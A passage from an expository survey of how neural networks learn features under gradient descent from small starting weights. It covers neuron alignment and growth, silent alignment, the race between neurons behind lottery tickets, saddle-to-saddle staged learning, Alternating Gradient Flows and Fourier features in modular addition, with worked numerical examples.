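g(x) is the average of the training answers, each multiplied by the similarity of its input to x. The step therefore stretches the activations along the input direction that correlates with the answers, a very early form of amplification. The factor d is 1 in the first hidden layer and 385 in the tenth, so deeper layers change much more.

Ridge regression shrinks predictions towards zero, most strongly along directions in which the inputs vary little. The new features scale the whole prediction back up by a single factor, which reduces the systematic error but makes the predictor more sensitive to noise in the training set. Without a ridge penalty, the new features have no effect on the predictor.

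Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. In their model the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + γ. The alignment ρ measures how far the target depends on that direction, σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers, and ψ = n/D is below 1. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that learned features win, with the penalty and the strength of the update suitably chosen, if

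(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³]

With γ = 10 and ψ = 0.2, the condition holds when ρ²/σ² is between about 0.13 and 0.48, as it is for ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1. With γ = 1, the ratio must exceed 1.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learned features can also perform better when it doesn't hold.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions (γ = 0) or the special direction is unrelated to the target (ρ = 0), the original features with a penalty of exactly σ² give the lowest error whenever the targets are noisy, and every predictor that uses the updated features does worse. Scaling the predictions back up doesn't help, because it only undoes useful shrinkage.

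This negative result depends on the network being linear. The original features can already express any linear target, so a training step can only change how strongly the predictor relies on each direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite a 2022 finding by Ba and colleagues that a single step can improve generalisation in a two-layer nonlinear network even when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Such inputs don't indicate which direction matters, so the network has to learn it from the target outputs.

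## Neurons turn towards useful directions and then grow, from 2018

Small starting weights let a ReLU network's features change and make the trained network much simpler than you would expect from its size. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018), Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly fitted large networks, such as one with 200 hidden neurons, to five points. The inputs were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the targets were 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. A network of that size can pass through five points in countless ways, but with small starting weights it usually joined neighbouring points with straight lines. When Maennel and colleagues scaled up the same random weights, the lines between the points became curved.

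Given one input and a constant term, a ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a point, called its kink, and a straight slope on the other. Early in training, the kinks slid along the input axis and gathered in a few places while the loss stayed almost constant. The loss fell only after that. Neurons with the same kink and the same active side add up to one larger neuron, so the network ended up equivalent to a much smaller one. A kink's position depends on the direction of the neuron's weight vector, not its length, so the neurons had turned before they grew.

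### Two equations for a small neuron

While every neuron is small, the network's output is close to zero, so the residual on each example is close to the target y. The other neurons then have no effect on how a given neuron moves. With n training examples, its motion depends on a single vector:

D = (1/n) × (the sum of y·x over the examples that activate the neuron)

Gradient flow gives

dw/dt = a·D

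da/dt = w·D

Suppose that a is positive and starts equal to ‖w‖, in which case the two stay equal. Let δ be the angle between w and D. The part of D along w has length ‖D‖·cos δ and lengthens the neuron, and the perpendicular part has length ‖D‖·sin δ and turns it. Hence

dδ/dt = −‖D‖·sin δ

d(ln ‖w‖)/dt = ‖D‖·cos δ

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) base their analysis in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* on equations of this form. A neuron with a negative output weight turns towards −D instead.

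Both rates are proportional to ‖D‖, so the two stages separate only because a small neuron has to double in size many times, as in the one-neuron network. Every change to w is along D, so the part of w perpendicular to D keeps its length, ‖w‖·sin δ, as long as the same examples stay active. When the cosine reaches 0.99, sin δ is 0.14, so the neuron has grown at most about sevenfold, which is less than three of the twenty doublings it needs if it starts at a millionth of its useful size.

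### A linear neuron in numbers

The equations are easiest to solve for one linear neuron, f(x) = a(w·x), with whitened inputs and the target β·x, where β has length 1. All examples are always active, so D = β. Split w into an on-target part p, along β, and an off-target part perpendicular to it, and let a start at 0. The first small step then changes only a, and w starts to turn once a has grown. While the output is small,

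p = p₀·cosh t and a = p₀·sinh t

and the off-target part is constant. After the first unit or two of time, p and a are both close to p₀·eᵗ/2. The table compares three starts.

| Neuron | Off-target part | On-target part at the start | Starting cosine | Time to cosine 0.99 | Time for on-target part to reach 1 | Cosine at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 1.00 |
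| B | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.96 |

When neuron A reaches a cosine of 0.99, its length is only 0.007 and the loss has fallen by about 0.01%. It then takes the same amount of time again to grow to a useful size.

Neuron B starts with the same off-target part as A and five times the on-target part. It reaches size 1 at t ≈ 8.3, when A's on-target part is still 0.2. Neuron C starts in the same direction as A and turns at the same pace, but it starts 300 times larger. Its on-target part reaches 1 before its cosine reaches 0.99, so much of its turning happens while the loss is falling.

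These solutions hold only while the output is small. Once p and a are both near 1, the output is near its target, so the residual is no longer close to the target. With the shrinking residual included, A's output passes half its target at t ≈ 9.9 and C's at t ≈ 4.4, when C's cosine is still about 0.96. The off-target part also starts to shrink at this stage, which completes the turn.

### Why ReLU neurons gather in a few directions

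In a ReLU network, D depends on which examples activate the neuron. Neurons activated by the same examples have directions in the same sector, and they all move towards the same D (or −D). If D lies within its own sector, the neurons there settle on it. Otherwise, they cross into another sector and start turning towards a different D. The data therefore determine a limited number of directions where neurons can end up.

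We can find these directions by hand for the five points above if we write each input as (x, 1) to include the constant term. A neuron that all five points activate has D = (0, 0.6), which gives a constant output. A neuron that is active to the right of −1 has D = (0.4, 0.4), which puts its kink exactly at −1. Its mirror image has a kink at 1. Neurons with positive output weights gather only in these three directions, however many neurons there are.

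Maennel and colleagues proved a general version for networks with one hidden layer. As the scale of the starting weights tends to zero, the function the network learns approaches one of finitely many functions, which don't depend on the number of neurons. They also found that ln ‖w‖ grows at a rate proportional to ‖D‖, so neurons heading for a direction with a larger ‖D‖ become large enough to affect the output sooner.

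They acknowledge that this limit is stricter than practice, and the five points show why. None of the targets is negative, so neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data until no point activates them. The remaining neurons, which have positive output weights, can't fit the targets because any neuron active at 0 is also active at −1 or 1, where the target is zero. A network with merely small weights still fits the points. Its neurons start to affect the output before all of the negative ones have switched off, and the negative ones that are left can grow later. The next section describes these repeated rounds of alignment and growth.

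### A full proof for perpendicular inputs

Boursier and colleagues followed the whole of training on data whose inputs are perpendicular to one another. They trained both layers of a ReLU network by gradient flow on squared error, starting from random weights of scale λ. The vector D₊ is the sum of y·x over the examples with positive targets, divided by the total number of examples, and D₋ is the same for negative targets. Suppose D₊ is longer than D₋.

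The neurons align while they are all still close to zero. Those that had positive output weights and were active on every positive example from the start then grow along D₊, and they fit the positive targets after a time of about ln(1/λ)/‖D₊‖. Their total squared length follows the same logistic curve as in the linear networks. The corresponding neurons for the negative targets take about ln(1/λ)/‖D₋‖. The loss stays on a plateau between these two times and then falls to zero. As λ tends to zero, the trained network becomes equivalent to one with two neurons, one along D₊ and one along −D₋.

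In a simulation with two training points and 60 neurons, the loss began to fall after about 5,000 steps, then plateaued again until about step 11,000. This matches the theory: ‖D₊‖ is exactly twice ‖D₋‖ for these two points, so the second drop should start about twice as many steps into training as the first.

The proof needs at least one neuron that starts out active on all the positive examples, and another for the negative ones. A random neuron is active on each of the perpendicular inputs with probability ½. With 20 positive examples, only about one neuron in two million has a positive output weight and is active on all of them. Boursier and colleagues expect narrower networks to fit the data too, but with more kinks and more plateaus.

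Perpendicular inputs matter more for the two-stage account because they ensure that neurons keep their direction once they are large. Neurons changed direction again while growing when Boursier and colleagues tried other data. They argue that the early alignment occurs for general data when the starting weights are small, but their proof that it finishes before growth begins covers only inputs that are almost exactly perpendicular.

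### Silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, described the same two stages in terms of the tangent kernel K. In a two-layer linear network with first-layer matrix W and output weights a,

K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + ‖a‖²·(x·x′)

The second term treats all input directions alike. As the rows of W turn towards the target direction β, the first term gives more weight to differences between inputs along β. If the inputs are whitened and the target has strength s, this turning takes a time of about 1/s, and the loss starts to fall at around ln(s/σ²)/s, where σ is the scale of the starting weights. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the features change while the loss barely changes.

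After alignment, the kernel keeps its shape and changes only in overall size. Rescaling a kernel makes training faster or slower but leads to the same final function. Nearly all of the fitting happens with a kernel of fixed shape, so, surprisingly, a network that learns features makes almost the same predictions as a kernel method that uses the network's final kernel, which is learned from the data, unlike a lazy network's kernel.

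Atanasov and colleagues tested this on a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel's match to the labels levelled off at about t = 50, but the kernel's size and the loss did not begin to change until about t = 300. The final kernel, unlike the initial one, reproduced the network's predictions on new images well. In a convolutional network (a Wide-ResNet) trained on 100 whitened photographs, the kernel also aligned with the labels before it grew much.

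The need for whitened inputs limits these results. Neighbouring pixels in ordinary images are correlated, so the kernel has to change shape while the loss is falling, and the trained network departs from the kernel prediction. Correlated inputs cause the same difficulty here that non-perpendicular inputs caused in the proof by Boursier and colleagues.

Depth also makes the separation between turning and growth less clear. In a three-layer network where each layer has weights of size λ, the gradient of each layer is proportional to the product of the other two, or λ². Relative to its size, the layer therefore turns at a rate proportional to λ, so smaller starting weights slow turning as well as growth. Atanasov and colleagues derived that the times for alignment and growth scale in the same way in deep linear networks, although alignment still came clearly earlier in their experiments.

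The 2021 analysis concentrated on a target with a single direction. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, treated networks that must learn many modes at once. The numbers of inputs, hidden neurons, outputs and modes all grow in proportion. One layer starts at exactly zero, and the other starts with random perpendicular columns of squared length 2ρ. As ρ tends to zero, the directions align within a time that doesn't depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value. The modes become visible on a timescale of ln(1/ρ), strongest first. At time c·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned those with strengths above 1/(2c), up to the number its hidden neurons can hold.

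The simulations used 500 inputs, 375 hidden neurons and 275 modes. As ρ decreased, the alignment error followed the same curve over time, but the loss began to fall later. The exact solution of 2013 assumed that the weights are already aligned with the modes when growth begins. These simulations help to justify that assumption, because the weights aligned from a random start, even with hundreds of modes aligning at once. However, the network is still linear, and the result depends on whitened inputs and a special kind of starting weights.

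### Ignoring irrelevant inputs

Neurons turn towards a vector that the training data define, but the resulting feature is useful on new data only if this vector points along a direction that matters for the task. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues tested this in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2021), using a task where the relevant direction was known. Their stripe model has random inputs in d dimensions, and the label depends only on the first coordinate. The label is negative when that coordinate is between −0.3 and about 1.19, and positive otherwise, so no single straight boundary separates the two classes.

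They trained a ReLU network with 10,000 neurons and defined an amplification factor, the typical size of the weights on the first coordinate divided by the typical size of the weights on the others. It starts at 1. Because it is a ratio, it is closer to a measure of alignment than of growth in length. In ten dimensions, a factor of 20 corresponds to a cosine of 0.99 between a weight vector and the first coordinate axis.

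When the output scale was small enough for the network to learn features, this factor grew exponentially before the network fitted its first examples. It then levelled off at a value proportional to √p, where p is the number of training examples. This limit follows from the equation for D. Once a neuron is aligned, the contributions of the irrelevant coordinates to D would cancel if data were unlimited, but with p examples they leave a random remainder of about 1/√p. The irrelevant weights therefore keep growing too, at about 1/√p of the speed of the relevant ones, so the amount of data limits how precisely a feature can align, however long training lasts.

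In the lazy regime, the factor did not grow, and the network needed far more data. In ten dimensions, Paccolat and colleagues predicted that ten times more examples would cut the test error by a factor of 2.3 in the lazy regime and 4.8 with feature learning, and their simulations agreed with the predicted trends. They also manually shrank the irrelevant coordinates as much as the trained network effectively had and gave the result to a lazy network, which performed almost as well as the network that had learned features. This is strong evidence that, on this task, feature learning helped mainly by making the network ignore irrelevant coordinates.

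### Amplifying a random tilt

A neuron's initial weights are only weakly aligned with any particular direction. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) proved that training can amplify this weak alignment into a useful feature, even when some of the labels are wrong.

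The data form four clusters. Those centred at μ₁ and −μ₁ have the label +1, and those centred at μ₂ and −μ₂ have the label −1. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular, so a linear classifier does no better than guessing. An adversary may flip a small constant fraction of the labels. Training changes only the first layer. Half of the output weights stay at 1/√m and the other half at −1/√m, where m is the number of neurons.

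A neuron with a positive output weight and no tilt towards either μ₁ or −μ₁ is active on about half of each of these clusters, so their contributions to D cancel. If the neuron instead has a tilt of about 1/√d towards μ₁, it is active on a fraction ½ + Δ of the cluster at μ₁ and ½ − Δ of the one at −μ₁. Δ doesn't shrink as d grows, because the spread within each cluster along the neuron's direction is also at most about 1/√d. The two contributions now add up to a vector proportional to 2Δ·μ₁.

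The starting weights are small and the learning rate is large, so the first step outweighs the starting weights. It raises the neuron's cosine with μ₁ from about 1/√d to a constant that doesn't depend on d. The later steps lengthen the neuron and keep it nearly perpendicular to μ₂. After a limited number of steps, the network's predictions match all the correct training labels and none of the flipped ones. The test error is close to the fraction of flipped labels.

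This extends the account beyond gradient flow and clean data, but it weakens the idea of a silent period, because the step that turns the neuron also makes its weight vector much longer. Since the output weights don't change, growth in one layer can't speed up growth in the other.

### The race between neurons

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, argues that the turning and growing of neurons should not be treated as separate. In Pinson's account, a neuron's norm growth depends exponentially on its angle to the target direction, so neurons that start closer to it are already growing faster while the others are still turning. The faster neurons then reduce the residual, which slows the growth of the rest.

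Pinson tested this on a task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. A network with one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons learned to tell the classes apart from grey-scale images of 1,024 pixels. In one run, with 200 images and very small starting weights, the loss stayed on a long plateau before it fell. The neurons' starting angles predicted to a large degree which neurons would end up with the largest norms, and their angles at step 500, still before the fall, predicted this very well. After training, Pinson merged the neurons that pointed in almost the same direction, which left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

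The separation was much weaker with a more conventional start, where the weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. The plateau disappeared, fewer neurons aligned, and merging them affected the loss. With 1,024 inputs, this start gives each neuron an incoming weight vector of length about 0.32, similar to neuron C's, although the comparison is loose because the pixels aren't whitened. Starting angles still predicted final norms, but less clearly. The exponential pattern was also fainter, and became fainter still with 2,000 images.

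The dependence on the angle is consistent with the equations behind the two-stage account. In Pinson's formula, the norm grows like exp(c·t·cos δ), where c is the strength of the target direction. This is what the equation for ln ‖w‖ gives when the angle is held constant. The objection rules out a strict separation of the two stages, but with small starting weights, most of the turning still comes before most of the growth. Pinson's experiments suggest that this order holds only roughly for starting weights of conventional size.

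The objection also explains which neurons end up producing most of the output, which the two-stage account leaves out. If neurons A and B from the table are in the same network, both are almost perfectly aligned long before the output matters, so alignment at that point doesn't distinguish them. But B's on-target part is five times A's, and it stays five times larger because the same shrinking residual slows both. Each neuron's output depends on the product of its weights in the two layers, so B supplies 25 times as much of the output as A, or 96% of the total. B gained most of this lead during the silent period.

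"Exponential" overstates how far such a lead can grow, at least in the linear case. The advantage compounds only while the angles differ. Once both neurons point along the target, they grow at the same rate, and the ratio between them stays at the ratio of their starting on-target parts. Among 250 random neurons that start like A, with a = 0, the largest on-target part is typically about 4.5 times the median, so the largest neurons stand out clearly but the rest are not negligible. Larger gaps can open between neurons that turn towards different directions, because a longer D gives a faster growth rate while the residual lasts.

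### Lottery tickets

Pinson offers the race as an explanation of the lottery ticket conjecture. Frankle and Carbin showed in 2019 that a large network often contains a much smaller one that performs about as well when trained alone. To find it, they trained the full network, removed the weights that ended up small, and reset the rest to their starting values. The small network performs well only with those starting values, which is why it is called a "winning ticket". The conjecture is that ordinary training of the full network works by finding and amplifying such a subnetwork.

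In Pinson's account, a winning ticket is a set of neurons that happened to start close to useful directions. This agrees with several earlier findings that Pinson cites. Researchers can identify tickets early in training, when much of the competition between neurons is already settled. The signs of the starting weights matter more than their exact sizes, as expected if direction is what matters. Tickets also carry over to similar datasets, which presumably share useful directions.

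The race explains which neurons become large better than it explains why a small network needs its original starting values. In the linear example, if B were removed, A would learn the task by itself only 1.6 units of time later. Almost any neuron there would be a winning ticket if trained alone. Starting values can affect final performance only if different starts lead to different features, or to none. This can happen in ReLU networks, because the sector a neuron starts in influences where it ends up, and some neurons switch off altogether. Pinson's experiments relate angles to norms, but they don't include the test that defines a winning ticket, which is to remove the losers and retrain the winners from their original values. Frankle and Carbin also removed individual weights, whereas the race is between whole neurons.

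Pinson gives two reasons why the neurons that lead early don't completely determine the outcome. Groups of neurons turning towards different directions learn at different speeds, so removing small neurons at a fixed time early in training could discard a slow group that the network still needs. The useful directions can also change when the loss falls, so neurons that started badly can still become useful.

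## Learning features one after another, from 2019

Once the first neurons have grown and removed part of the residual, the neurons that are still small begin to turn towards what remains. If this happens several times, the loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before each sharp drop. Since 2019, theorists have worked out why the plateaus last so long in small networks and what these networks learn at each drop.

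### Why the loss stalls

On a plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Even a product of two weights, a and b, with the loss ½(s − ab)², has a saddle point where both weights are zero. Raising both weights from zero to a small value ε changes the loss by −sε² + ½ε⁴. With s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss falls from 0.5 by only 0.0001. The weights' exponential growth therefore takes a long time to reduce the loss noticeably.

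A network with several modes has more of these points. Suppose it has learned the strongest mode and its weights for the others are still near zero. The learned mode has no gradient because its residual is zero, and the others have almost none because their weights are small. Martin and colleagues prove that every intermediate stopping point in their two-layer linear networks is a saddle of this kind, where the loss falls if any unlearned mode grows.

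The waits become infinite as the starting weights shrink to zero, so Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) rescaled time to describe this limit in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*. If a mode starts with strength e^(−δ) in each of two layers, it appears after a time of about δ/s. With time measured in units of δ, its learning curve approaches a sudden step at time 1/s as δ grows. After k of these steps, the network computes the best prediction that a linear map of rank k can make, where the rank is the number of modes in the map. Gidel and colleagues also proved a version for ordinary gradient descent when the learning rate is small compared with the gaps between the singular values.

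For gradient flow, they assumed that the input correlations nearly follow the modes' patterns, whereas the 2013 appendix required an exact match. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured a mismatch of 0.028 for MNIST, 0.030 for CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for a shrunken version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. All three fit the stricter assumption of whitened inputs much worse, with a mismatch of about 0.7. However, the proof of the step-like limit requires the mismatch to vanish extremely fast as the starting weights shrink, so it doesn't strictly cover a fixed mismatch of even 0.03.

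### How small the starting weights have to be

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, asked whether learning in stages also happens at realistic starting sizes. They call the learning of two modes incremental if the stronger one is nearly complete while the weaker one has barely begun. Each entry in the table is the largest starting value of the product of the layers at which learning is still incremental, calculated from their equations with 90% as "nearly complete" and 10% as "barely begun". The weaker mode has strength 1.

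| Strength of the stronger mode | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.024 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000075 | 0.010 |
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0007 |

With two layers, starting ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount to each mode's wait, so the gap between two modes of similar strength grows very slowly as the starting value shrinks. With four layers, the wait and the gap are both roughly proportional to one over the square root of the starting product. In the last row, each weight would have to start at about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in the two-layer network but could start at 0.16 in the four-layer one. Gissin and colleagues prove that, in general, the starting value must be exponentially small in a two-layer network but only polynomially small in a deeper one.

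They think this may be one reason large networks generalise. A network that adds one mode at a time may fit the training data after learning only a few modes, and then no residual error is left to make the others grow.

### From saddle to saddle

The networks in both of these analyses start with weights that already line up with the modes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) starts with random weights instead, and describes when training is lazy and when it proceeds in stages. In a network of width n, each starting weight has variance n^(−γ). If γ is below 1, a very wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and training is lazy. If γ is above 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum. The two distances are comparable when γ = 1, which corresponds to the maximal update parameterisation.

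Jacot and colleagues then fixed the width and let the starting weights shrink to zero. They proved that the weights leave the saddle at zero along a path on which every layer has rank 1, and that this path leads to a second saddle. The proof guarantees this for networks of up to three layers. For deeper networks it gives only a probability of at least one half, because the saddle at zero is so flat that they couldn't rule out the weights getting stuck there. They conjectured that training continues through saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer network to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, and the loss curve showed three plateaus.

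In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved that a simplified nonlinear network learns in stages. They used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, but trained only the attention weights and kept each weight matrix diagonal. The output then depends on the trained weights only through products of pairs, uᵢvᵢ, although it can depend on these products in any smooth way. If the weights start at size α, product i becomes noticeable after a time of about ln(1/α)/|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss falls as that product grows. The product with the largest |gᵢ| becomes noticeable while the others are still negligible. The loss then drops quickly, every gᵢ changes, and the next stage begins. At most one product becomes noticeable per stage, so the rank of one attention head's weight products rises by at most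 one. The proof also relies on assumptions about the path of training, which they checked in experiments.

They also trained vision and language transformers without these simplifications. The difference between the trained and starting weights had low rank, and the rank grew gradually. The pattern was clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the rank grew less. This agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of its mechanism. A model with fixed features also learns some directions well before others, so the rank of its weight changes could rise gradually without any saddles.

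### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues developed a procedure, Alternating Gradient Flows, that predicts when each drop in a two-layer network's staircase-shaped loss curve will happen and how large it will be. The procedure approximates training that starts from very small weights by alternating between two simpler problems.

It divides the neurons into dormant ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. The residual r depends only on the active neurons, so the dormant ones have no influence on one another. Let θ be the list of all the weights of a dormant neuron, incoming and outgoing. The neuron's utility is

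U = the average over the data of r(x) × (the neuron's output if θ is rescaled to length 1)

Utility is thus a measure of how well the neuron's output correlates with the residual. Gradient flow turns the neuron towards directions of higher utility and changes its length according to

d(ln ‖θ‖)/dt = κ·‖θ‖^(κ−2)·U

where κ is the number of weights that multiply one another in the neuron's output. A linear or ReLU neuron has κ = 2, and the equation then agrees with the one for a small neuron in the previous section. Its logarithmic length increases at rate 2U, and the running total of 2U is its accumulated utility. If its starting length is ‖θ₀‖, it reaches length 1 when the accumulated utility reaches ln(1/‖θ₀‖). Kunin and colleagues calculate this time for every dormant neuron. The earliest is the jump time, when that neuron becomes active.

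The second problem is cost minimisation. The dormant neurons stay fixed while the active ones, including the new one, follow gradient flow until the loss stops falling. The procedure treats this drop in loss as instantaneous because its duration stays bounded as the starting weights shrink, while the wait before it grows without limit. An active neuron can become dormant again during the drop.

The active neurons now leave a new residual, which changes each dormant neuron's utility. The dormant neurons keep their directions and lengths, so a neuron that nearly became active in the first round needs to grow only a little more in the second. The rounds continue until no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum.

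### Two rounds by hand

One example is a diagonal linear network, the kind Nam used, with two inputs and the output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Each pair of weights counts as one neuron. Both inputs have variance 1, their correlation is −0.5, and the correct answer is y = 4x₁ + 3x₂. Each pair starts with a = b and a length of e^(−10), about 0.000045, so it becomes active when its accumulated utility reaches 10. Because a = b, the pair is already aligned, and its accumulated utility rises at a rate equal to the average of xᵢ·r.

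At the start, r equals y, so its average product is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 with x₁ and 3 − 2 = 1 with x₂. Pair 1 becomes active at time 4, when pair 2 has accumulated 4 of the 10 it needs. With pair 1 alone, the loss is lowest at a₁b₁ = 2.5, which is less than the correct value of 4 because x₂ tends to be low when x₁ is high. The new residual is y − 2.5x₁, and its average product with x₂ is 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25. Pair 2 therefore accumulates the remaining 6 in 2.67 units of time and becomes active at 6.67. Both a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ then move to their correct values.

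| Stage | Time | Average of x₁·r and x₂·r | Accumulated utility of pair 2 | a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.5 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 6.5 |
| Before the first drop | 4 | 2.5 and 1 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 6.5 |
| After the first drop | 4 | 0 and 2.25 | 4 | 2.5 and 0 | 3.375 |
| Before the second drop | 6.67 | 0 and 2.25 | 10 | 2.5 and 0 | 3.375 |
| After the second drop | 6.67 | 0 and 0 | active | 4 and 3 | 0 |

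If the residual had not changed, pair 2 would not have become active until time 10. Learning x₁ made x₂ more than twice as useful, so the correlations at the start of training are not enough to predict when a feature will appear. If you solve the gradient-flow equations from the same starting weights, the two pairs reach length 1 at about 4.0 and 6.9. The second prediction is a little early because the first drop takes some time. With smaller starting weights, this error becomes a smaller share of the total wait.

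For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the true sequence of saddles and jump times as the starting weights shrink to zero, by showing that in this limit it becomes identical to an algorithm Pesme and Flammarion derived in 2023 from gradient flow. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture that training adds one rank at a time and give formulas for the losses and jump times. The formulas match their simulations, including some in which the input correlations don't follow the modes' patterns. It is an open question whether gradient flow converges to the procedure in other two-layer networks.

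### Fourier features in modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock. With p = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2. The task is best known for delayed generalisation, but here the network trains on every pair of numbers from 0 to p − 1, so there are no new examples to generalise to. Researchers found that networks trained on this task represent a number a by waves such as cos(2πka/p), called Fourier features, where k is a whole-number frequency. Such waves place the numbers around a circle, so addition becomes a rotation and sums wrap around automatically.

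A neuron that squares its input can do this addition. Suppose it adds a wave in the first number, cos A, to a wave in the second, cos B. The square contains 2·cos A·cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), and cos(A + B) is a wave in the sum of the two numbers. The other terms cancel when several neurons use the same frequency with different shifts. Six neurons are enough for one frequency.

Kunin and colleagues encode each number by shifting a fixed list of p entries, the template, by that many places. Any template is a sum of waves, and its Fourier coefficient at frequency k measures the strength of wave k. They prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights are waves at the template's strongest frequency, and that the utility has no other local maxima. The maximum is proportional to the cube of the coefficient at that frequency. Once the network learns that frequency,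 the residual no longer contains it, and the utility of the remaining dormant neurons is highest at the next strongest frequency. The network should therefore learn frequencies in decreasing order of coefficient size.

Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20, 18 neurons, and a template of three waves. The coefficients were 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5, so the maximum utilities were in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1. The formulas give a loss of 6.56 initially and 1.56, 0.31 and 0 after the three drops. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order. When they ran the procedure numerically from the same starting weights, it closely followed the strength of each frequency in the network's output.

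The timing is harder to predict with a formula. Three weights multiply one another in each neuron's output, so κ = 3, and growth is very slow at first. A neuron that starts at length 0.001 has to accumulate 999 units of utility to become active, compared with 6.9 when κ = 2, and it needs about half of the 999 units just to double its length the first time. Turning slows down in the same proportion, so it can take up a substantial part of the time before the neuron becomes active. The formula for the jump time assumes instant alignment, so it gives only a lower bound.

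In the usual version of the task, the template has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. All of its Fourier coefficients are the same size, so the theory doesn't predict an order, and the starting weights presumably determine which frequencies the network learns first. The experiment supports the theory for a template designed to have a clear order, but doesn't explain why a network trained on the usual version picks particular frequencies.

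### Narrow networks inside wide ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why the stopping points in many architectures are simple functions. A one-neuron network can reach its lowest possible loss and still not fit the data. A two-neuron network computes the same function if both neurons have the original neuron's incoming weights and its output weight a is split between them into 0.3a and 0.7a. Each gradient in the larger network is equal or proportional to one in the one-neuron network, so all of them are zero. Adding a neuron with zero weights has the same effect. Every wider network therefore contains the best one-neuron solution as a point with zero gradient, and under mild conditions that point is a saddle. The same construction places the best two-neuron solution inside networks with three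 or more neurons, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by effective width, the number of units left in a network after merging duplicates and removing unused ones. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across the image) in a convolutional layer, or a head in an attention layer. Low effective width means low rank in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network, like the ones Maennel and colleagues saw in 2018.

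Training can also keep the effective width low between saddles. Two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical. Two ReLU neurons stay proportional if the weights of one are a positive multiple of the other's. If the weights leave a saddle along a path that adds only one effective unit, they move toward the best solution with the new number of effective units, which is usually the next saddle.

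*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves this for the first step in a very small nonlinear case. From small and balanced starting weights, both neurons turn towards one shared direction and then grow at nearly the same pace until they are close to a saddle, where the network behaves as if it had only one neuron.

### Data and chance as causes of staged learning

Zhang and colleagues find two causes for why training adds only one effective unit at a time. In a linear network, the cause is the data. All the neurons grow along all the modes at once, but faster along stronger modes. If the weights start at size ε, then when their part along the strongest mode reaches a size of about 1, the rest is only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. With ε = 0.0001, the rest is about 0.002 for singular values of 3 and 1, so the weights are almost exactly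 rank 1. For singular values of 1.1 and 1, it is about 0.43, so the two modes largely emerge together.

If each unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights, units learn one after another because of chance differences in their starting weights. This applies to attention without its usual nonlinearity, because the key and query weights multiply each other. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second has reached only 0.002. Under exponential growth, the second would be at 0.5. The slower neurons in the previous section kept a fixed share of the leader's size, but here their share shrinks as the leader grows. Attention heads therefore become useful one at a time, even if the data don't favour one direction over another.

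Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction on linear networks and linear attention, with three modes to learn. Making the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units had little effect on the linear network, whereas adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because the largest starting values are closer together when there are many random heads. Jacot and colleagues did find longer plateaus in wider networks for γ above 1, but in their experiments the starting weights also shrank with width.

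### When the plateaus disappear

Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus in both kinds of network. With intermediate starting weights, the plateaus are hard to see, but the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. With large enough starting weights, training no longer passes near the saddles.

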